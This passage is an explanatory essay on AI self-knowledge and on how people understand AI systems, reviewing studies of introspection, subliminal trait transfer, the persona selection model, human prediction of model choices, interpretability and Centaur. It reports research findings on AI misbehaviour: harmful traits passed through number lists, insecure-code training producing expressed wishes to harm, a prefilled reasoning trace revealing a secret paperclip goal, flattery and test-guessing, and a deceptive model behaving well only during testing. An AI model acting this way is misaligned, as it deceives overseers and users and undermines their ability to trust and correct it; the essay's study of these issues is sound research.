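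Some researchers have looked for a stronger kind of self-knowledge. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern for a concept directly to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Sometimes they said they did, although an observer who saw only the prompt could not have known that anything had been added. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in those trials too. These models may have noticed something odd without detecting what had happened to their activations.

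Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Their conclusion seems right for private information of any kind, but the evidence that a model can monitor its own thoughts is weaker.

### Catching a trait from a relative

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect of shared origin. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same base model on the lists. This copy had been told nothing about owls, but the training raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12 percent of the time to about 60 percent.

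The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial parameters. Worse traits can pass between models in the same way. When a teacher tended to give harmful answers, students trained on its lists of numbers sometimes did too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

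Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified case. Teacher and student start with the same adjustable numbers, and someone has changed the teacher's slightly. Let t be the list of those changes, and let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs shifts when each adjustable number changes a little. The change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jt. The student still gives the original outputs, so Jt is also the error that training tries to correct. One small step of training then changes the student's numbers by s, where

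s is proportional to JᵀJt

Here Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two lists of changes item by item and add up the results:

t · s is proportional to |Jt|², which is never negative

So a small step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whether the outputs are about owls or numbers. If the student had started with different parameters, its table would be different and its error would no longer be Jt, so this guarantee would not hold. Repeated training on real models is more complicated, but this explains why a common start matters.

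The student now behaves more like the teacher, but that doesn't mean it understands the teacher. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists of numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, the model didn't pick up the trait. Models also failed to identify the trait when asked to look for it. A student that understood its teacher should be able to say something about what the teacher likes, but we know only that this student says it likes owls itself.

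Transmission could still make understanding easier later. A student that has picked up the teacher's preference for owls is a little like a person who catches someone else's disgust, which simulation theorists see as a step towards recognising it. If asked to guess the teacher's favourite animal, the student might answer from its own preference and be right. To test whether it had any information specific to the teacher, we could also ask it to guess an unrelated model's favourite animal. If it said "owl" again, it would just be projecting its own preference onto other models.

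## How well do human analysts understand AI systems?

People can project their own preferences onto a chatbot, just as a student model might answer "owl" whichever model we asked it about. Projecting onto other people is often fairly harmless, because they tend to want similar things. With a language model, the risk depends on how much the model has in common with us. Sober doubts that our own case is evidence about computers, but he allows that it could be if there were a common cause. AI researchers disagree about how much of a common cause human writing provides.

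### Characters learned from human writing

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that AI assistants are a lot like people. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their argument has two steps. The first is that a network that learns to predict text has to learn to model the people in it. For example, a version of Claude that had only learned to predict text continued a story about Linda, who wanted a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wanted himself. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the network needed some model of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

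Second, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant selects and refines one such character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant and distinguish from the network that produces it. Attributing goals to the network may be a mistake, but we can sensibly discuss the Assistant's goals, just as we can discuss David's.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence is a result that surprised many researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The connection isn't obvious, but a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the models didn't begin to express this desire elsewhere. They compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if she is praised for bullying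 but learns to act if she is praised for playing a bully in the school play.

Researchers have also found signs of this inside the networks. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues admit that such findings may make their theory look stronger than it is. Features that a network reuses from the text it was trained on may be easier to interpret than ones it develops later, so researchers may mostly be finding the humanlike ones.

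In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky complains that aliens and AIs in fiction get angry just as humans do. But a network that learned from those stories might play such a character. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. They think it very unlikely that anything in the model's later training encouraged that goal.

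This common cause supports only some inferences. Human writing can connect a network's concept of anger with ours and make the Assistant say what an angry person would say, but that doesn't show that the system feels anything. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Human writing explains the promise well, even though the model had no blazer to wear.

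### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also starts from the fact that models learn from human writing, but he emphasises how strange the result is. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he calls language models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". In an interview excerpted on Simon Willison's blog, he says that evolution made brains, while developers make models by having them imitate people, and he thinks this leads to a different kind of intelligence.

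In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world, so they have strong drives such as fear and the pursuit of status. Failing at any one task could kill them, which favoured general competence. A language model first learns to imitate every sort of text, then is rewarded for solving set problems and pleasing users, and failing at a task doesn't kill it. Karpathy thinks this explains why models try to guess what a task is testing, flatter people, and can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. He expects anyone who thinks of models as animals to keep misunderstanding them.

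The two sides disagree less than it seems, and mainly about which part of training matters more. Karpathy says the models' roots in human writing make the picture confusing, and Marks and colleagues accept that much more training by reward could produce goals that don't belong to any character. The table shows what an observer would expect under each view.

| Situation | If the model mainly plays a humanlike character | If rewards mainly shape the model |
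| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewards one bad habit | It picks up other habits of people who have that one. | It repeats the habit where training rewarded it. |
| The model solves a hard problem | It can usually solve easier problems of the same kind. | It may fail at easier problems that training didn't cover. |
| A user is wrong but wants agreement | A character who is honest elsewhere is honest here. | It tends to agree, because users reward agreement. |
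| Developers train it more by reward | People can read it as well as before, provided a humanlike character could earn the rewards. | Experience of people becomes a worse guide. |

The insecure code fits the middle column, but there is also plenty of evidence for the right-hand one. Models that can do advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected its answer.

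Marks and colleagues reply that an author with limited abilities can write a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have believed it. This explanation is reasonable, but like Goldman's appeal to wrong inputs, it could excuse almost any failed prediction. It does have one testable consequence. If the character's intentions are humanlike and only the execution is faulty, people should be better at predicting what a model will try to do than whether it will succeed.

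Understanding the character may not be enough even to predict what the system prefers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offered it two tasks, one it liked and one it strongly disliked, and flipped a coin to choose between them. The network then continued the user's side of the text. In one example, the coin landed on the preferred task 88 percent of the time and on the other 1 percent of the time. The version that had only learned to predict text typically gave the two tasks about even chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the network wrote for the user.

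### Guessing what a model can do

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people judge a language model's abilities. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task.

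People's estimates didn't change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but the changes that did occur were fairly predictable. For example, people seemed to assume that a model that fails an easy question will also fail a hard one. This assumption works well for people but can be wrong for models. Llama-2-70B, a Meta model, correctly answered an economics question about income and spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one.

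Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. They estimated those expectations with BERT, a small language model that they had trained on the survey. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is how likely people think a correct answer is, and α is how much weight wrong answers get. Someone with a given α should rely on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, that threshold is 50 percent, and if α is 99, it is 99 percent. The table gives average scores for four of the models, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

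| Model | 50 percent threshold | 90 percent threshold | 99 percent threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little, but worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence. But the differences in the last column are tiny and result partly from the formula. When α is very large, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4 usually gets the first question right, which raises people's confidence before it fails the second. A good human student would mislead people in the same way, so this result isn't strong evidence that GPT-4 is especially alien.

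In a smaller but more informative experiment, the same researchers told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which, so participants couldn't apply different assumptions to the two. Participants' confidence predicted how well people would do better than it predicted how well models would do. The experiment covered only chemistry and logic questions, and only 15 people supplied the human answers, but it directly supports the idea that our sense of what is difficult fits other humans better than it fits machines.

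*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing that they didn't. This expectation is understandable, because abilities do tend to go together in people, but it is misplaced when applied to the AI.

The models in these experiments are old, and current ones rarely fail at such simple arithmetic. But better models aren't necessarily easier to judge, because a user who sees fewer mistakes has fewer clues about where the remaining ones are.

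### Guessing what a model will choose

If models have humanlike intentions, people should do better at predicting their choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested this with 300 Americans. Participants made nine choices involving small sums of money, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet on a 35 percent chance of tripling the stake, or how much to give a stranger. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choices on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10 percent.

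In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also expected the model to choose as they had. For example, those who gave away a lot tended to expect it to be generous. But everyone was predicting the same average choice by the model, so a participant's own generosity didn't indicate what that choice was.

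He and colleagues describe what people expect from the model with a formula:

expected choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × bias

The bias is the difference between the model's actual choice and the average human choice. The number ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the model, and r is the share of the bias that they foresee. Someone with accurate beliefs would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. Suppose that people bet 50 tokens on average, the model bets 80, and Maya bets 20. If her ρ is 0.3 and her r is 0.2, she expects the model to bet (0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 50) + (0.2 × 30) = 47 tokens. Her guess is too low mostly because she expects the model to behave like an average person.

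In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted the choices of other people. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate. Simulation theory would predict this, but it would also make sense if people were applying general beliefs about human behaviour, because those beliefs would fit humans better too.

Participants who used AI more were no better at predicting its choices. They may get too little feedback to improve, unlike people who work with macaques. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for financial advice seldom learns what it would have advised someone else.

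GPT-4o is an older model and had to choose without writing out any reasoning, so a newer model might make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is likely to last longer, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same model. They also show mathematically that when users overestimate how much a model resembles people, improving the model can do harm. A user who sensibly ignored a bad model may start delegating decisions to a slightly better one that still isn't good enough.

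People can also predict a model's choices without putting themselves in its place. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses those beliefs to predict other responses. In less capable models, the link between belief and action was weak and noisy. More capable models came closer to a simple rule, acting once their belief in something passed a threshold. Dennett's intentional stance depends on this kind of regularity, and an extraterrestrial could use it as well as we can.

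### Predicting mistakes from the training task

Knowing a model's origin can also help people who don't share it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues studied language models somewhat as a biologist might study an unfamiliar animal, by asking what problem had shaped them. Because the models had learned to predict text from the internet, the researchers expected them to do better on tasks that are common online, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood should make no difference.

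In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who follows the rule carefully can decode an unlikely sequence of words as well as a likely one. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of the likely sequences but only 13 percent of the unlikely ones. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with less common shifts.

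In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 performed much better overall but showed the same pattern. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since a current system can write a short program to decode the messages.

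The method is still a good example of how an outsider can use knowledge of a mind's origin. Nobody on the team had learned language by predicting billions of web pages, but they knew that the model had, and they worked out the consequences. Empathy would have misled them, because a cipher that shifts letters by 12 is no harder for people than one that shifts them by 13. But knowledge of a model's origin can go out of date. Developers now add a great deal of other training, and analysts outside a company may know little about it.

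### Looking inside

Researchers who can read a model's activations are in much the same position as Lem's operator, who can see every number but still has to work out what the numbers mean. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network, traced how its features influenced each other, and checked some of the results by altering activations in the real model. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the size of the answer, while others computed its last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding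 the tens.

The model had probably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, but it had developed its actual method by training to predict correct answers. The common cause therefore made the explanation sound human but also made it misleading. Singh and colleagues mention psychological research showing that people, too, often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

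Self-reports can also seem to reveal more about a model's inner workings than they do. In an earlier study, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input text could predict the labels at least as well.

When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model wrote poetry, they expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The model planned its rhyme as a human poet might, even though it did not add numbers as a schoolchild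 would, and the researchers could only discover this difference by examining its internal workings.

Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Different runs of a method can also find different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose repeatedly trained the same kind of feature-finding program on one Llama model, changing only the random starting numbers. In one large example, only about 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. A feature labelled "deception" could therefore partly reflect the random numbers a program started with.

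Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the failures that most worry safety researchers. A deceptive model, for example, could pass every behavioural test by behaving well only during testing.

### Learning from a machine that never read a book

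AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned less from humans than any language model has. It started with the rules of chess and learned everything else by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Any similarity between its chess ideas and ours therefore can't come from human writing. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of those ideas to people in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

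1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished positions where it preferred one plan to another.
2. They discarded patterns that seemed to be present in human games as well.
3. They tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each remaining pattern from examples, and kept those it could learn.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then gave them new positions to solve.

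All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often after the lesson than before. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, it is impressive that some of the best players in the world could apparently learn something new about chess from another mind's activations.

The result doesn't mean that people can learn every concept AlphaZero uses, because the researchers had discarded the ones that were hard to teach. Despite their different histories, the grandmasters and AlphaZero also had the same board, rules and aim, so a grandmaster could look at the position AlphaZero was responding to. Davidson thought that interpretation depends on this sort of common object. It would be much harder to teach someone a concept from a network that sorts industrial sensor signals.

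A grandmaster who always finds AlphaZero's move may still not have learned the concept behind it. As with Quine's "gavagai", two different ideas could lead to the same move in every position anyone has tried. The difference hardly matters for playing chess, but it would matter if we wanted to predict what AlphaZero would do in a very unusual position.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so our words often won't fit a machine's. We could use a familiar word anyway and be misled, or describe the activations in such detail that nobody could use the description. They recommend inventing new words that are precise enough to be accurate and general enough to reuse.

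Researchers have trained new words for language models by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers. This doesn't show that we need new words to understand machines, since English already has the word "length". In later work, though, Hewitt and colleagues found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to a concept but affect the model's behaviour in much the same way as the new word for it.

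Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about our existing vocabulary. If dangerous behaviour comes from humanlike characters, it should have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Analysts could then use examples of these from human writing to find the corresponding patterns in a network. But Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account predicts that a model's written reasoning will stay readable. A model might treat that reasoning as a character's thoughts, which we should be able to understand, or as working notes, which could be in any useful shorthand.

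The two proposals could both be right about different parts of the same model. "Resentment" might be an accurate word for why an assistant refuses to help, while no existing word describes how it adds two numbers. We could test a word, old or new, by checking whether analysts given it predict the model's behaviour in new situations better than analysts without it.

### A machine that predicts people

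AI models can also be used to predict human behavior. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, including more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next. When tested on people whose choices it hadn't seen, it did better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. It also worked after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

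Centaur is only partly an outsider, because it started as a language model trained on a great deal of text by and about people. But its specific training seems to matter too. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, BERT was better than GPT-4 at predicting when people would change their minds about a model, although GPT-4 is far more capable. BERT had trained on more than 18,000 human judgements, while GPT-4 had been given only ten examples.

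Critics object that Centaur's predictions don't explain anything. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested the model outside its usual experiments in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025). People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. A system with anything like human short-term memory would have failed, so Centaur must predict people's choices through a different process from the one people use to make them.

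Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a related doubt by replacing the task descriptions given to Centaur with an instruction to choose a particular option. A person would have followed the new instruction, but Centaur often kept giving the answers participants had given in the original experiment. It may have relied on statistical clues in the format or the earlier choices and made little use of the task's meaning.

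Binz and colleagues accept that prediction is only a first step, and they suggest how it could lead to explanation. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple psychological model did not, and used them to improve the simple model. Centaur did not explain those choices, but its correct predictions helped the researchers identify which ones their own theory should have been able to predict. In one experiment, the improved model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.
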